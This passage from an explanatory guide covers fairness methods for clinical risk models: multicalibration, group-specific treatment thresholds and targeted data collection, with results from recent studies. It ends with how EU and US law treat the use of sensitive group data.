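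*Multicalibration* checks and corrects predictions across many overlapping groups. It sorts each group's predictions into ranges, such as 0 to 10%, and compares the average prediction in each range with the observed rate. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it adjusts those predictions. Adjusting one group's predictions can worsen another's calibration, so it repeats the checks until every sufficiently large group is within the tolerance.

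Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested multicalibration on 160,016 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models predicted whether doctors would admit the patient, which happened in 38.8% of White patients' visits and 13.7% of Black patients' visits. Lett and colleagues rejected demographic parity because it would have pushed predictions far from the observed admission rates.

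| Groups used for recalibration | Average calibration error, general hospital | Average calibration error, children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Race or ethnicity and gender, each on its own | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of race or ethnicity and gender | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The errors are averages over the combined groups, such as Asian men. The improvement barely affected ranking performance, with AUROC staying within 0.01 of the original. But errors on new visits were still well above the procedure's tolerance of 0.01, partly because some groups were small. For American Indian and Alaska Native men, who made about 0.1% of the visits, the remaining error was 0.097 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.159).

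Multicalibration also makes predictions agree with the *recorded* outcome, whatever produced it. Admission, for instance, is a doctor's decision. Some of the gap in admission rates between Black and White patients may come from differences in age or illness, but if Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to be admitted, a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce that unequal standard.

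### Set thresholds by group

Even with calibrated risks, a shared threshold can give the two groups very different error rates. In the running example, suppose a better scan gives four levels of evidence that are equally informative in both groups.

| Evidence of disease | Share of cases | Share of non-cases | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 5% | 47% | 67% |
| Moderate | 30% | 15% | 18% | 33% |
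| Weak | 20% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| None | 10% | 55% | 2% | 4% |

A clinic with a 20% treatment threshold will treat patients with moderate evidence only if they belong to group B. It can equalise the two groups' error rates by lowering group A's threshold to 15%.

| | A at 20% | A at 15% | B at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 480 of 800 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| False alarms | 360 of 7,200 (5%) | 1,440 of 7,200 (20%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) |
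| Precision | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The lower threshold finds 240 more cases in group A but raises 1,080 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each additional case. That is slightly more than the four that a 20% threshold implies the clinic would accept. The clinic would also treat patients in group A at a lower risk than patients in group B. It could instead equalise the rates by raising group B's threshold to 40%, but that would miss another 120 cases in group B without finding any more in group A.

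Both error rates match here only because the evidence is equally informative in both groups. If the model were worse at recognising the disease in group A, lowering that group's threshold until the false negative rates matched would usually give it a higher false positive rate than the other group.

The case for separate thresholds is stronger when the scores are wrong by a known amount. In the earlier balanced model, a true risk of 20% appeared as 23.5% in group A and 12.0% in group B. Using those two figures as thresholds would apply the same standard to everyone without recalculating any scores.

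Lett and colleagues also tried training a model to reduce the highest false negative rate in any subgroup while maintaining overall accuracy. Unlike a requirement of equal rates, this objective does not reward missing more cases in the subgroup with the lowest rate. The average false negative rate across subgroups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the general hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital.

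### Collect the cases that are missing

Changing the threshold can't make up for mild cases missing from the dataset, so the developer may need more records. The kind of record matters, and simply raising a group's share of the data often doesn't help.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (April 2026), Tan, Shen and Chen tested how adding training data affects accuracy for different racial groups, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its own patients, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. They found no statistically significant relationship between changes in a racial group's share of the training data and changes in accuracy for that group. Adding more people from the group alone didn't reliably help either, nor did choosing the hospital with the most similar patients. At one hospital,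 adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

Small samples weaken the evidence that there is no relationship. In half of the hospitals, a test set of 400 would contain fewer than 30 Black patients on average. Small samples also make some of the largest changes hard to interpret. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group contained only 17 Black patients, so a single patient can change accuracy by almost six points.

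Added data tended to help when it brought the model's share of positive predictions closer to the group's true rate. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 5% of a group when 15% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Still, the result gives developers a reason to check the outcome rate in any new data source, as well as the number of people it contains from the group. They should choose sources using validation data and keep the final test set separate.

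Adding data from a poor source could still reduce accuracy even after recalibration. Tan and colleagues write that combining the two steps improved the worst results, but their figures show this only for White patients. With the worst source, recalibrating increased the average loss of accuracy from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for "Other" patients. They learned a single correction from just 200 people, which may explain some of this loss.

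AEquity also guides data collection. It prioritises one group if the combined data are harder to learn than either group's data alone, and otherwise uses a balanced sample. On chest X-rays, this narrowed the AUROC gap between Black and White patients for all nine findings, but the reasons differed between findings. The table shows four of the nine findings.

| Finding | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
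|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For oedema and atelectasis, the new data helped both groups. For pneumonia, the gap closed because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation it got worse for everyone.

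More data can do harm if the labels are biased. Suppose 10% of group B have a disease but doctors record only half of the cases. With 200 records, the observed rate would be about 5%, give or take 3 points, and with 20,000 the margin would shrink to 0.3 points. The estimate would be no closer to the truth, but the developer would have much less reason to doubt it. A flexible model could also learn more exactly which cases doctors leave out. Extra data caused similar harm in the census experiment by Li and colleagues.

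### What the law allows

Laws often distinguish between using group data to examine a model and using it to make decisions about a person. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to make it easier to use such data to examine models. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct harmful biases in their data. A new Article 4a, which replaces Article 10(5), lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose when strictly necessary. It gives the same permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems, but does not require them to test for bias.

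The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. The developer must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission therefore suits calculating training weights or auditing error rates. A deployed model that needs each patient's ethnicity would need a separate legal basis. Sex and age are not among the EU's special categories of data, so Article 4a doesn't govern their use, although discrimination law still applies. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

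Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule applies this to clinical algorithms and requires providers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination from them, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the US health department (HHS) confirmed in a June notice that the rest remains in force (HHS (2026)). A hospital that uses race as an input or sets thresholds by race should therefore be able to show a medical reason for doing so. HHS has also announced a rule limiting its enforcement of Title VI, a separate civil rights law, to intentional discrimination, partly because it believes the older provisions encouraged "racial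 balancing".

Lenders have much less freedom to use group membership. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars them from discriminating by race, sex, age and other listed characteristics (Mayer Brown, 2026), so a lower approval threshold for one racial group would be very hard to defend. The accompanying regulation also covered neutral-looking rules with unequal effects until July 21, 2026, when the federal consumer finance regulator removed that provision (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Opponents have sued, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the change in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. It is less clear whether the law bars training weights based on race than separate thresholds, because the weights shape the model but aren't used in the decision about a particular applicant.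 A lender should get legal advice before using them.
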